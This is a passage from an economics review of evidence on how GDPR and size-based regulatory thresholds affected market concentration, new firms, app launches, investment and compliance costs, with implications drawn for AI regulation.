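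The remaining gap is still large, probably in part because the studies viewed the websites from different places. The archive's computers are in California, so their scans would miss changes that websites made only for Europeans. When Johnson and colleagues scanned their own sample three months after the deadline, websites contacted an average of 1.4 fewer suppliers for a visitor in France than for one in the United States. Peukert and colleagues reply that a second dataset, collected from users' browsers, shows a decline for visitors both inside and outside the EU. Their main sample also contains many more websites outside the law's reach than Johnson and colleagues' sample does, with 62 per cent having neither a European owner nor a European audience.

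The studies' findings seem to differ on which websites reacted most. Johnson and colleagues found the deepest cuts among popular sites with many adverts. In Peukert and colleagues' larger sample, the change came mostly from less popular sites. The findings differ partly because the studies used different measures. Johnson and colleagues counted suppliers, and a popular site with 40 suppliers can drop four more easily than a small site with five. Peukert and colleagues measured proportional changes, and had only 599 sites among the world's top 1,000 to compare with the rest. Neither result settles whether GDPR was harder on small websites.

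Both studies also lack a proper control group for a difference-in-differences comparison, because GDPR reached foreign websites as well as European ones. Johnson (2023) highlights this problem in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the GDPR literature. The case for a causal effect rests mainly on timing, as three quarters of the drop in the French scans happened between 23 and 28 May. In the Californian data, websites that distribute pirated films and music, and so have little reason to obey a privacy law, showed no significant change. Together, these findings are good evidence that GDPR caused the first drop, but much weaker evidence about the state of the market six months later, when other changes in the industry could have built up.

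### Why websites kept the largest suppliers

Economists had expected consent to be the main cause. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) models rules that require firms to obtain consumers' consent. It predicts that such rules would favour firms offering a wide range of services and do most harm to small and new firms, especially on the advertising-supported internet, where price does not soften the effect. A user's single agreement to Google's terms may cover many Google services, while a specialist has to ask for permission to provide just one.

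GDPR requires a consent notice to name every company that will receive the data. This could lead websites to keep only companies their visitors would recognise, in which case concentration should have risen more on websites with a consent tool. It rose by 25 points both on websites with a consent tool and on those without.

This was a weak test of the theory, because consent requirements constrained websites very little in 2018. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 popular European websites that August, in which none listed its suppliers on the first consent screen. Many websites contacted their suppliers before the visitor had responded to the consent request. The test does show that consent notices did not cause the concentration of May 2018. Campbell and colleagues could still be right about a consent rule that firms obey, and Peukert and colleagues still think that Google benefited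 from being able to collect consent easily.

Product quality is a simpler explanation. A website told to share less data will drop the suppliers it values least. If Google's platform brings in most of its advertising revenue and a smaller exchange adds a little, the website will drop the exchange, even if both are equally safe legally. Websites' treatment of Google and Facebook in 2018 supports this explanation. Both companies stayed out of the industry's consent standard that year, and most websites kept them despite the extra work of sending each a separate signal.

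The same detail would also fit if websites chose large suppliers out of legal caution, because those suppliers seemed less likely to get them into trouble. Under GDPR, a website that outsources may still share responsibility with its supplier for a violation, and visitors can sue the website for damage the supplier caused. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020), an earlier draft of their study, describes a 2019 case in which the EU's highest court held a website jointly responsible with Facebook merely because its pages carried a "Like" button. A website can rarely inspect what a supplier does with data. It may assume that a large company has better lawyers and more to lose, or that regulators will pursue the large company first.

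There is good evidence that legal risk drove the cuts. Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped about twice as many suppliers as websites with a large share. Compliance costs alone would not explain this, but the fines would, because they depend on worldwide revenue. A website with 5 per cent of its visitors in Europe risks the same maximum fine as one with the same revenue and 95 per cent, but has much less European income to lose by cutting suppliers. Three months after the deadline, websites with no European visitors had dropped about one supplier on average, compared with 2.8 for websites with up to a tenth of their visitors in the EU.

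It is harder to show that legal risk also made websites favour large suppliers. The best evidence is how Google's share changed in different markets. Peukert and colleagues found that it rose by 1.4 percentage points in visitor statistics and 0.4 points in advertising, both of which depend on personal data. It fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players and 0.4 points in content delivery, where Google was even more dominant. If websites had kept to the market leader everywhere, Google should have gained in all four. Caution about personal data fits these results better, although Google's products may also have been better, relative to their rivals, in the two markets where it gained. Johnson and colleagues do not rule out either explanation, and neither dataset can separate them because neither includes prices or the quality of a supplier's compliance.

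### The part played by fixed costs

GDPR imposed fixed compliance costs on suppliers, which had to audit their systems, rewrite contracts and prepare for breaches. But very few suppliers left the market in 2018. A few mobile advertising companies announced that they were leaving Europe, but the largest supplier to vanish from the French scans in the first week had served only 78 websites. Over the whole period, suppliers that disappeared had accounted for 2.0 per cent of the original links, and new suppliers added almost exactly as many. Of the 361 suppliers with more than 100 websites each, 93 per cent lost some of those websites.

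The speed of the change also counts against fixed costs as the direct cause. Suppliers had known about the law for two years, and their costs did not jump in the last week of May. Websites' exposure to fines did change that week. A fixed cost is also unlikely to explain why concentration rose and then fell back within seven months, unless suppliers stopped paying it.

Fixed costs borne by websites could still have favored large suppliers. Suppose that checking a supplier's contract and data practices costs a website 2,000 euros, whatever the supplier's size. The check is worthwhile for a supplier that earns the website 10,000 euros a year, but not for one that earns it 1,000. The small supplier then loses the customer even if it complies with the law at no cost. A company such as Google has a further advantage, since one review may cover several of its products. Peukert and colleagues make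 a similar point about liability, arguing that GDPR made it less risky to move data within one firm than between firms.

Large suppliers may also have seemed safer because they could more easily afford fixed costs such as a legal department. In that case, fixed costs caused the customers' caution, and the two explanations are the same. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to find suppliers of similar size whose compliance differed, or small suppliers with a trusted certificate, and see which ones websites kept.

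Neither study covers firms that never started. Evidence on entry, investment and profits has to come from elsewhere.

For AI laws, the difference between costs to suppliers and risks to customers matters most when lawmakers set size thresholds. Exempting a small model provider does not reduce the risk to a downstream firm that remains liable for the model it uses, and it may make the firm trust that provider less.

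## GDPR's effect on new firms, investment and profits

Economists have used data on app launches, venture capital deals, company accounts and cloud computing to study whether GDPR discouraged new firms. Most of their studies report harm, and many report greater harm among small firms. The size of the harm and the strength of the evidence vary widely.

### Problems of measurement

Johnson describes three problems with most of this research. One is the lack of a clean control group, which also affected the studies of websites' suppliers. GDPR took effect in about 30 countries on the same day, so any other shock to Europe's economy after May 2018 would look like an effect of the law. Researchers have tried to address this by comparing industries that sell a lot to the EU with industries that sell little, or each website with itself a year earlier.

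Compliance and enforcement were also uneven. In surveys, most firms admitted that they weren't compliant at the deadline. By September 2022 a public database listed 1,279 fines, most of them for 10,000 euros or less. A study may therefore find little harm because many firms ignored the law.

Finally, GDPR leaves researchers with incomplete data. When visitors refuse consent, a website's analytics software may stop recording them, so its recorded traffic can fall even if the site has as many visitors as before. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) uses Adobe's records for 1,084 online firms. Recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12 per cent, but the researchers had to separate the real decline from the missing data.

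### The apps that developers never launched

The largest reported effect was in Google's app store. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million Android apps every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available rose to 2.8 million by the end of 2017, then fell by about 32 per cent within a year. Exits jumped from roughly 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when GDPR took effect. New app launches fell by 47 per cent.

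Launches were harder to count than exits. The researchers found new apps through Google's lists of similar apps, often months after launch, so the most recent quarters would always seem to have too few launches. They corrected for this by comparing the number of apps of the same age, for instance those found within one quarter of launch, before and after GDPR.

Users probably lost little from the exits, because the apps that left had only about 3 per cent of total usage between them. Their developers already knew that few people wanted them, whereas a developer deciding whether to launch an app does not yet know how popular it will be. About 50 of every 1,000 new apps reach 100,000 installations within a year. If developers could foresee which ones would succeed, a law that prevented 472 of the 1,000 launches would prevent only failures. If success were pure luck, it would prevent about 24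 of the 50 successes. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, or 20 out of 50, which is close to the fall expected if success were pure luck.

To put a value on the lost apps, they estimated a model of how people choose between apps. Each app *j* has an average appeal *δⱼ*. A parameter *σ* measures how easily one app can replace another, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that apps are perfect substitutes. Consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, is then:

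(*M*/*α*) × ln(1 + *D*^(1 − *σ*)), where *D* = Σ exp(*δⱼ*/(1 − *σ*))

*M* is the number of Android users and *α* converts appeal into money. The researchers estimated *σ* at 0.361 from changes in the number of available apps. Removing 47.2 per cent of apps at random reduces *D* to about 52.8 per cent of its old value and *D*^0.639 to about 66 per cent. The logarithm makes the fall slightly smaller. The full calculation, averaged over 500 random removals, gives a fall of 32 per cent, from 45.0 billion to 30.6 billion dollars a quarter.

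This loss is a forecast for a distant time when every available app dates from after GDPR. It also assumes that developers have no foresight, although successful launches fell somewhat less than launches in general, which suggests they have some. When Janßen and colleagues allowed for a little foresight (a correlation of 0.12 between an app's predicted and actual quality), the forecast loss fell to 17.5 per cent. Some of the lost apps may also not have been worth their cost, since a new app takes some of its users from existing ones. The researchers calculate that the store had too many apps before GDPR if the true consumer surplus was less than 28 per cent of their estimate.

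The model shows how a modest cost can deter many entrants. In the simulation, nearly half of apps disappear and usage per app rises by about 31 per cent. An increase of only 31 per cent in an app's fixed cost, relative to what it earns per user, is therefore enough to cause that loss. In the Cournot model, the same increase in fixed cost would lower *N* + 1 by about 13 per cent. The number of apps falls more because apps compete only weakly. When one disappears, the others gain few users, so many must disappear before the rest can cover the higher cost.

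Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, doubt that GDPR caused the exits. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and Kollnig and Binns argue that it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 on a single day in March 2018 and by another half a million by the end of April, weeks before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store stayed constant in the quarter when GDPR took effect.

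Janßen and colleagues rely partly on the kinds of apps that left. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to exit within a quarter as those that did not (29.7 against 15.6 per cent), and the apps that exited had received few updates. But Google's clean-up could explain both patterns, because it targeted old apps and, according to Kollnig and Binns, apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. GDPR also did not seem to matter more for European developers. About 42 per cent of their apps exited in the following year, compared with 38 to 50 per cent in six countries outside the EU.

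The evidence that GDPR reduced app launches is much stronger than the evidence that it removed a third of existing apps. Launches also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up did not affect. The fall began before May 2018, which could mean that developers were anticipating GDPR or that the app market was maturing. GDPR probably did reduce launches, though perhaps not by the full 47 per cent.

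### Venture capital and new firms

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and, as a check, in the rest of the world. After GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell by 26 per cent relative to the United States. Johnson notes that the fall was largest for young companies and for those that work with data, sell to consumers, or operate in health care or finance. A privacy law should affect these firms most, which makes it more likely that GDPR was the cause.

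The 26 per cent could still be too high, because investors can move their money from Europe to the United States. If each had 100 deals and GDPR moved ten European deals to the United States, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. The comparison would show a difference of 20, although Europe had lost only ten. In related work, Jia and colleagues found that foreign investment in European start-ups fell by more than local investment. They suggest that foreign investors were less certain what GDPR would cost.

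Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022) compared sectors within the United Kingdom by their share of the data protection regulator's enforcement cases. According to Johnson, the more scrutinised sectors had 12 per cent less entry and 13 per cent more exit than the others. If 10 per cent of a sector's firms normally enter each year and 10 per cent leave, those changes would shrink the number of firms by 2.5 per cent a year.

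This design misses any harm that GDPR did to all sectors equally, and the regulator may have investigated sectors whose firms were already in trouble. The British study and the study of venture deals are evidence that GDPR deterred small firms, but not that large firms took their place, because neither study tracks the customers that the missing firms would have served.

### Profits and the cost of data

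Koski and Valmari (2020) compared the accounts of nearly 267,000 EU and US firms from 2014 to 2018. They found no clear effect on profit margins across all industries combined, but in data-intensive industries, such as banking and communications, European margins fell by 1.9 per cent relative to American margins. Johnson lists this among the studies in which small firms suffered more. The data end in 2018, when GDPR had been in force for only seven months, so the fall may partly reflect the one-off cost of preparing for it.

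Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) used a larger sample of almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries. They measured each industry's exposure to GDPR by the share of its output sold to the EU, and attributed lower profits and sales to the law. Smaller firms again did worse, according to Johnson.

Koski and Valmari found a 1.9 per cent fall in margins, much smaller than in Wu and Liu's simulation, where a startup's margin dropped from 13 to minus 7 per cent. But company accounts cover firms that stayed in business long enough to file them, so Koski and Valmari's average can leave out some that failed.

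The most detailed evidence on costs comes from cloud-computing records. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026) used a large cloud provider's data on about 37,000 firms. They kept only firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States, and compared firms in the same industry with similar earlier usage. Data storage in the two groups had followed similar trends before GDPR. Two years afterwards, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data than the American ones and did 15 per cent less computing.

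The researchers used these changes to estimate what GDPR cost firms. They estimated that firms cannot easily replace data with more computing and, given that, that European firms behaved as if GDPR had made data 22 per cent more expensive on average, and 28 per cent more expensive for software firms. Because data is a small part of what firms spend, total production costs rose by only 0.6 per cent for software firms and by less than 0.1 per cent for manufacturers. The increase totals 18.1 billion euros a year across all EU firms in the industries they studied.

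The cost of data rose less for firms with more employees. This cost is variable and includes securing each customer's records and answering requests to see them. Demirer and colleagues could not have detected a fixed cost, such as a data protection officer's salary, because it does not affect how much data a firm chooses to store. Small firms therefore seem to have paid more for each unit of data even before counting fixed costs. The arithmetic example at the start assumed that a variable cost was the same percentage of revenue for every firm, but a large firm may pay less per unit, perhaps because it has automated the work.

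The sample leaves out multinationals, which may have the lowest costs per unit. It also leaves out firms founded after GDPR, because it includes only firms that were using the cloud provider well before the deadline.

### AI start-ups

Bessen and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI start-ups, so their study is the closest to AI regulation. Johnson reports that GDPR had led these firms to create new positions, move resources to compliance and delete data. Creating a position is close to a pure fixed cost, while deleting data may deprive an AI company of what it needs to train its models.

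Start-ups with European customers used much the same data protection methods as start-ups without any. GDPR may have changed practice everywhere, or start-ups may have adopted these methods anyway because their customers wanted them. If customers were the reason, GDPR caused less of the cost than the survey answers suggest. But a survey cannot reach start-ups that have closed or never opened, so it misses any costs GDPR imposed on them.

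Martin and colleagues (2019) interviewed start-ups and lawyers and also heard mixed accounts. Some interviewees said GDPR had made start-ups abandon products and limited their access to data for AI. But the law also created demand for compliance software and encryption. By 2023 there were 368 companies selling privacy technology, nearly eight times as many as in 2017.

GDPR may also have made buying AI firms more attractive to established companies. Venkatesan and colleagues (2022) found that it increased the return on assets from such acquisitions, especially in customer experience and cybersecurity. If AI laws have the same effect, capability could move to large companies through acquisitions, even if no start-ups fail.

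### Website traffic over a longer period

Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior*, examined traffic to 6,387 popular websites in 13 countries until the end of 2019. They compared each website with five others in the same industry that had similar earlier traffic, using only visits that GDPR did not cover, those of non-Europeans to non-European websites. Weekly visits fell by 4.9 per cent in the first three months and by 10.0 per cent over 18 months, so a study that ended in the summer of 2018 would have missed about half of the decline.

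The smallest tenth of websites lost 21.5 per cent of their visits over 18 months. The largest tenth lost 9.0 per cent, and mid-sized websites lost 5.8 to 7.3 per cent. GDPR seems to have hurt the smallest websites most, but mid-sized ones gained ground on the largest, so traffic as a whole did not necessarily become more concentrated. Even the smallest sites in this sample ranked among the thousand most popular in some country. Including sites with fewer than 1,000 visits a week increased the average loss.

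GDPR probably caused at least part of the decline. Miller and colleagues compared European visits with other visits at each of 1,104 websites outside the EU. After three months, European visits had fallen by 19 per cent at the sites that depended most on Europeans, and by a statistically insignificant 0.9 per cent at those that depended on them least. A worldwide shift away from small websites would not produce this pattern. The results also agree with those of Goldberg and colleagues, who estimated the real fall in page views after four months at between zero and 8.1 per cent.

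News sites were an exception. Lefrere and colleagues (2026), in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?*, found no effect on the sites' total traffic, although page views per user eventually fell by about 3.9 per cent. An earlier version of the paper also found no reduction in the number of new articles. This may be because readers don't easily give up a source they value. Miller and colleagues found that websites people visit for pleasure lost nearly twice as large a share of their visits as those people visit for practical purposes.

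### Innovation in large firms and gains in privacy

A long-running survey of German firms does not fit the pattern of small firms suffering most. Blind and colleagues (2022) found that 35.0 per cent of firms in the 2018 survey said data protection rules hampered their innovation, while 4.7 per cent said the rules helped. According to Johnson, larger firms were more likely to report either effect.

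This does not necessarily mean that GDPR burdened large firms more. A company with 50 projects is more likely than a company with two to have at least one that runs into a legal obstacle, even if the rules delay the same fraction of projects in both. The survey also counts how many firms noticed an effect, not how much it cost them. It does suggest that firms with large legal departments can still have trouble with GDPR.

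GDPR also achieved some of what lawmakers wanted. The 26 per cent reduction in stored data is a gain in privacy. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, cites evidence that tracking companies matched their records of the same person less often after GDPR. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location, fell from about 50 to 44 per cent. Part of that decline continued an earlier trend.

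Whether these gains outweigh the losses depends heavily on how one values privacy. Janßen and colleagues estimate that each Android user will eventually lose 28.74 dollars a year from having fewer apps. Using two earlier studies of how much users value not granting an app a permission, they value the improvement in app privacy at only 1.13 to 11.25 dollars. But when Sobolewski and Paliński (2017) asked Polish students what GDPR's rights were worth to them, the answers averaged 6.50 euros a month, or 78 euros a year. That figure covers every company that holds a student's data, not only app developers, and people may not pay what they say they would in a survey.

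### Fixed costs and other causes

GDPR could have hurt small firms in several ways unrelated to fixed costs. It made advertising less profitable and new customers harder to find, and it exposed firms to legal risks they did not fully understand. If these effects account for most of the damage, the GDPR studies are a poor guide to AI laws that mainly require tests and documents.

The app study cannot separate the effect of higher costs from that of lower revenue per user, because both increase the number of users an app needs. A developer will launch an app only if the expected revenue from its users covers the cost of development. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, whose answers suggest that costs rose and revenue fell. Administrative burdens were a problem for 85 per cent, and 38 per cent of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. One in seven had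 withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Apps that sold something to their users were less likely to disappear than apps that did not. This suggests that restrictions on the use of personal data may have caused some of the exits, because they would mainly hurt apps that relied on advertising, while a fixed cost per app would apply to both kinds. However, apps that sell things may also earn more, and so be better able to pay a fixed cost.

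Small websites may lose a larger share of their advertising revenue under GDPR than large ones, which would put them at a disadvantage even if compliance cost them nothing. Johnson cites research in which the price of an advert doubled when it came with a cookie that could identify the visitor across websites. If an advert earns two cents with consent and one cent without, a website where 90 per cent of visitors consent loses 5 per cent of its advertising revenue, and one where 60 per cent consent loses 20 per cent. There is indirect evidence that smaller websites obtain consent less often, and one large publisher with a high consent rate lost little revenue.

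Restrictions on finding new customers probably explain part of the fall in traffic. Websites lost visitors, but the visitors who remained came almost as often as before. Miller and colleagues think either that websites could no longer use personal data to attract people with targeted adverts, or that people had become more wary. Well-known websites depend less on such adverts because many of their visitors come directly.

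Legal risk is harder to measure. One developer in the German survey described the legal situation as uncertain and had withdrawn several small apps to reduce the risk. A small firm may find it cheaper to drop a product than to pay a lawyer to say whether it is legal. The risk then becomes a fixed cost, because the lawyer's fee does not depend on how many users the app has. Clearer rules would reduce this cost without exempting anyone.

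Company accounts also do not show whether fixed compliance costs explain the lower profits. Chen, Frey and Presidente found lower sales as well as lower profits, so lost business may explain part of the damage. Koski and Valmari found thinner margins, which could come from higher costs or lower prices, and accounts do not show whether any extra costs were fixed. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates that put compliance costs at 1.7 million dollars for small and medium-sized businesses and up to 70 million for the largest companies. Total compliance costs therefore grew with company size, though perhaps less than in proportion to revenue.

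All of GDPR's requirements took effect on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them caused the damage. None of these studies isolates the effect of a fixed cost on entry. An AI law that requires a safety plan would not reduce a firm's advertising revenue, so applying the 47 per cent fall in app launches or the 26 per cent fall in venture deals to such a law would probably exaggerate the harm. Uncertainty about what the law requires could have a more similar effect under an AI law, especially on a start-up that has to persuade investors before it has any revenue.

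## How compliance costs vary with firm size across industries

Company accounts rarely list compliance spending separately, so the GDPR studies do not show how much firms of different sizes spend on it. Payrolls are more informative because most compliance spending pays for employees' time. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used payrolls to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with federal, state and local rules.

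### Compliance work in the wage bill

They began with a US government database that describes occupations through 19,636 short task statements. Using keyword searches and a manual check, they identified 829 tasks related to regulation and scored each between 0 and 1, with lower scores for tasks that also serve other purposes. They then calculated the fraction of each occupation's working time spent on regulation by averaging its tasks' scores, weighted by the tasks' importance. Compliance officers have the highest fraction, at 34.3 per cent.

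A government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces records how many people each employs in every occupation and what they earn. For the years 2002 to 2014, the researchers calculated:

compliance share = Σ (fraction of time × employees × wage) / Σ (employees × wage)

where the sums run over all occupations in the firm. Suppose a firm employs one compliance officer on 80,000 dollars and 19 people on 50,000 dollars whose jobs involve no regulation. Its compliance share is 0.343 × 80,000 divided by 1,030,000, or about 2.7 per cent.

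The average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition, and 3.33 per cent by a broad one that includes taxes. The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Trebbi and colleagues estimate that, by the narrowest definition, the share for firms with about 500 employees is about 47 per cent higher than for the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than for the largest. The largest firms therefore spend a share about 25 per cent higher than the smallest, whereas a simple fixed cost would take a larger share of the smallest firms' wage bills.

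The inverted U also appears when the researchers compare firms within one industry and state, and when they follow the same firm as its size changes. It is clear in finance and retail but weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

### Why the burden peaks at mid-sized firms

If every firm paid the same fixed compliance cost, that cost would fall steadily as a share of the wage bill as firms grew. Size thresholds can instead produce an inverted U. Suppose employees earn 50,000 dollars each, and a duty costing 400,000 dollars a year applies to firms with at least 500 employees. A firm with 499 employees pays nothing, a firm with 500 pays 1.6 per cent of its wage bill, and a firm with 5,000 pays 0.16 per cent. If many duties begin at various sizes up to 500 employees and few begin later, the average burden will rise up to that size and fall beyond it.

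Uneven enforcement could also explain the low burden of small firms, which may ignore rules if inspectors rarely visit. Trebbi and colleagues tested this by looking at which compliance tasks firms spent more on after 12 federal agencies changed either the hours of compliance work their rules required or the number of their regulatory staff. Tasks that firms spent more on when the required hours rose account for 97 per cent of the gap in burden between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. Spending on tasks that respond to enforcement staffing hardly varies with firm size.

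This makes thresholds a more likely explanation than lenient inspectors. The evidence is not conclusive, because staff numbers do not show which firms inspectors visit, and about a third of the tasks did not clearly belong to either group.

The way firms organize compliance work is also evidence of fixed costs. The share done by specialists is nearly three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50, probably because a small firm cannot keep a specialist busy. Firms that operate in several states spend more on compliance than single-state firms of the same size, but seem to concentrate the work in a few offices.

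Even so, most compliance spending seems to grow with the firm. Firms in the largest size group have over 4,000 employees, at least eight times as many as firms at the size where the burden peaks. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, the largest firms' burden would be at most an eighth of the peak, but it is only about 15 per cent below it. Large firms also face additional rules, such as those for publicly listed companies, which may hide some of their savings from scale.

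The measure leaves out several costs that probably matter more to small firms, including outside lawyers and consultants. Industry surveys put these at 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but a firm with ten employees is more likely than a bank to hire a lawyer by the hour. The measure also excludes the unpaid time an owner spends on paperwork, the initial cost of learning the rules, investments that firms abandon because of them, and firms that never opened. The burden on the smallest firms may therefore be heavier than their payrolls suggest.

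### Regulatory costs and market power

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) uses government cost estimates instead of payrolls. US agencies have to estimate what a major rule will cost and whether it will affect small firms. Singla found exact yearly costs for 400 rules and used them to train a language-processing model to find the costs in others. A second model identified the industries each rule covers. The data contain about 3,000 rules from 1970 to 2018, many of them on the environment, transport or workplace safety. They exclude antitrust and financial rules, for which agencies do not publish comparable costs.

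The main test compares workplaces of different sizes in the same industry, state and year. When an industry's regulatory costs double, employment falls by 1.5 per cent in small workplaces and rises by 1.4 per cent in large ones. The number of small workplaces falls by 1.4 per cent, and the number of large ones rises by 1.2 per cent. The losses occur in workplaces with fewer than 100 employees and the gains in those with more than 1,000, with no clear effect in between. The employment gap between the smallest group (one to four employees) and the largest widens by 7.7 per cent.

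Among listed companies, a doubling of compliance costs raises the markups (price minus the cost of producing another unit) of the top tenth of firms by sales by 3.8 per cent relative to those of the bottom half. Profit rates rise by 1.2 percentage points in the top tenth and do not change in the bottom half. Singla calculates that regulation explains 31 per cent of the rise in industry concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and 37 per cent of the rise in the largest firms' markups.

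Two checks support a causal reading. Small and large workplaces followed similar trends before costs rose, and rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. If agencies were regulating industries that were already concentrating, the abandoned rules should also have appeared to increase concentration.

But the comparison can only show how small firms fared relative to large ones, because it removes any effect that is equal for all firms in an industry and state. A rule that made small firms shrink by 5 per cent and large ones by 2 per cent would produce the same three-point gap as a rule that made small firms shrink by 1.5 per cent and large ones grow by 1.5 per cent. The finding that large firms grow is therefore less certain than the finding that the gap widens.

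Singla also reports that small firms face an average cost of $9,093 per employee, against $5,246 for large firms. This difference is partly due to Singla's assumption that every cost is fixed and divided equally among the workplaces a rule covers, which makes the estimated cost per employee lower in a large workplace even if it spends far more in total. The results on employment depend less on this assumption because they use changes in cost over time.

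Singla also examined companies' public comments on proposed rules. Large firms had a 64.5 per cent probability of opposing a rule that exempted small firms and an 81.0 per cent probability of supporting one that did not. This is consistent with large firms trying to raise their rivals' costs, but they may simply think it unfair to exempt their competitors.

The two American studies measure different things, which explains some of their disagreements:

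| | Trebbi and colleagues | Singla |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What firms pay employees for compliance work | What agencies estimate that rules will cost |
| Rules covered | Federal, state, local and some private rules | Major federal rules, mainly environmental and safety |
| Yearly cost | $79 billion to $289 billion in 2014, depending on the definition | Almost $1 trillion by 2018 |
| Growth | About 1 per cent a year after inflation, half as fast as the economy | Rapid since the late 1990s |
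| Smallest firms | Lowest share of wages | Largest loss of ground |

Both papers find signs of fixed costs and find that exemptions protect many small firms. Singla's figures even show that small firms paid less than large ones until the late 1990s and still pay less in retail.

Singla reaches a different conclusion from Trebbi and colleagues about which firms bear the heaviest burden. This is partly because Singla's averages count most firms with fewer than 500 employees as small, including many close to the size at which Trebbi and colleagues find the burden peaks. That difference cannot explain Singla's finding that the very smallest workplaces lose most. They may lose most even though they spend least, because a cost that is minor for a larger firm can close a shop with three employees, and a closed shop has no payroll to measure. Singla also finds that small firms do worse in industries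 that rely heavily on outside finance, which suggests that some cannot borrow enough to cover the cost.

### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law lets researchers study a size threshold directly. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing scheme and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. It must also follow a more complex procedure to dismiss nine or more people at once.

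Many French firms seem to stop growing just before they reach 50 employees. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but *Why small isn't always beautiful* (Microeconomic Insights) shows that France has too many firms just below this threshold and too few at every size above it. American data show no such break. The French manufacturers just below the threshold are also unusually productive (American Economic Association, 2016), so the firms that hold back may be the ones with the most to gain from growing.

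*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that the rules act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for firms above the threshold. It puts the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lose most, large firms lose less, and small firms gain.

The threshold also affects innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size but drops among firms with just under 50 employees. Firms usually innovate more when foreign demand for their products grows, but those just below the threshold respond much less.

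A calculation based on their model shows why. Suppose a firm earns 100,000 euros from each of 13 products, and a fourteenth would take it to 50 employees. The model treats the rules as a 2.6 per cent tax on profits, which the firm would then owe on all 14 products. The tax would be 36,400 euros, so the new product would add only 63,600 euros to profit. With the values the researchers chose, innovation per product is proportional to the square of this gain. Because 0.636² is about 0.40, a firm just below the threshold innovates about 60 per cent less per product than a firm well below it. A firm well above the threshold keeps 97.4 per cent of the profit from each new product and innovates about 5 per cent less per product than a firm well below it.

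Few firms are right at the threshold, so most of the total loss comes from the many firms above it. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent, and reduce welfare by at least 2.2 per cent. The rules reduce only incremental patents, because a firm with a radical idea can expect to grow far enough past the threshold to make crossing it worthwhile. These figures cover only the costs of the rules, and Aghion and colleagues note that the rules could still be worth having if people value job security highly enough.

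Some economists doubt that the threshold changes firms' real size so much. In an earlier French study, summarised by Fondation iFRAP, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2011) called the effects on the distribution of firms "barely perceptible". Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) argue that firms under-report their staff. Their evidence is that the break at 50 does not appear in social security records when employees are counted as the labour code requires. Aghion and colleagues reply that those records are also flawed, with up to 18 per cent of the hours data estimated, and that their own estimate relies mostly on firms well away from the threshold. If under-reporting is common, the threshold reduces growth less, but some workers go without protections they are legally due.

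Evidence from other countries also suggests modest effects. Italian firms face stricter rules on dismissal above 15 employees. Schivardi and Torrini's *Identifying the Effects of Firing Restrictions through Size-Contingent Differences in Regulation* found that firms near that threshold were about 2 percentage points less likely to grow, but that the rules had little long-run effect on firm sizes. Ewens, Xiao and Xu's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024) studied US listed companies that keep their market value below the level at which stricter disclosure rules begin. It estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1 per cent of its market value, but that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

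### The burden near a threshold

Sullivan (2025), in a public comment on anticompetitive regulation, cites such studies as evidence that exemptions keep some firms small, as theory predicts. An exemption therefore moves part of the burden to firms near the threshold. Some stay below it and give up growth to avoid the cost, while those just above it pay the full cost with few sales to spread it over. The same could happen to an AI developer close to a limit on revenue or training compute.

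How far above a size threshold a regulation does harm depends on whether its cost is fixed or variable. The French cost is almost entirely variable. Aghion and colleagues, citing earlier work by Garicano and colleagues, report that the fixed part is less than one worker's yearly wage. That is why France has too few firms at every size above 50 employees. A fixed cost would discourage firms close to the threshold but barely affect firms many times larger. France's 5.7 per cent loss of innovation is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a law that mainly requires a safety plan.

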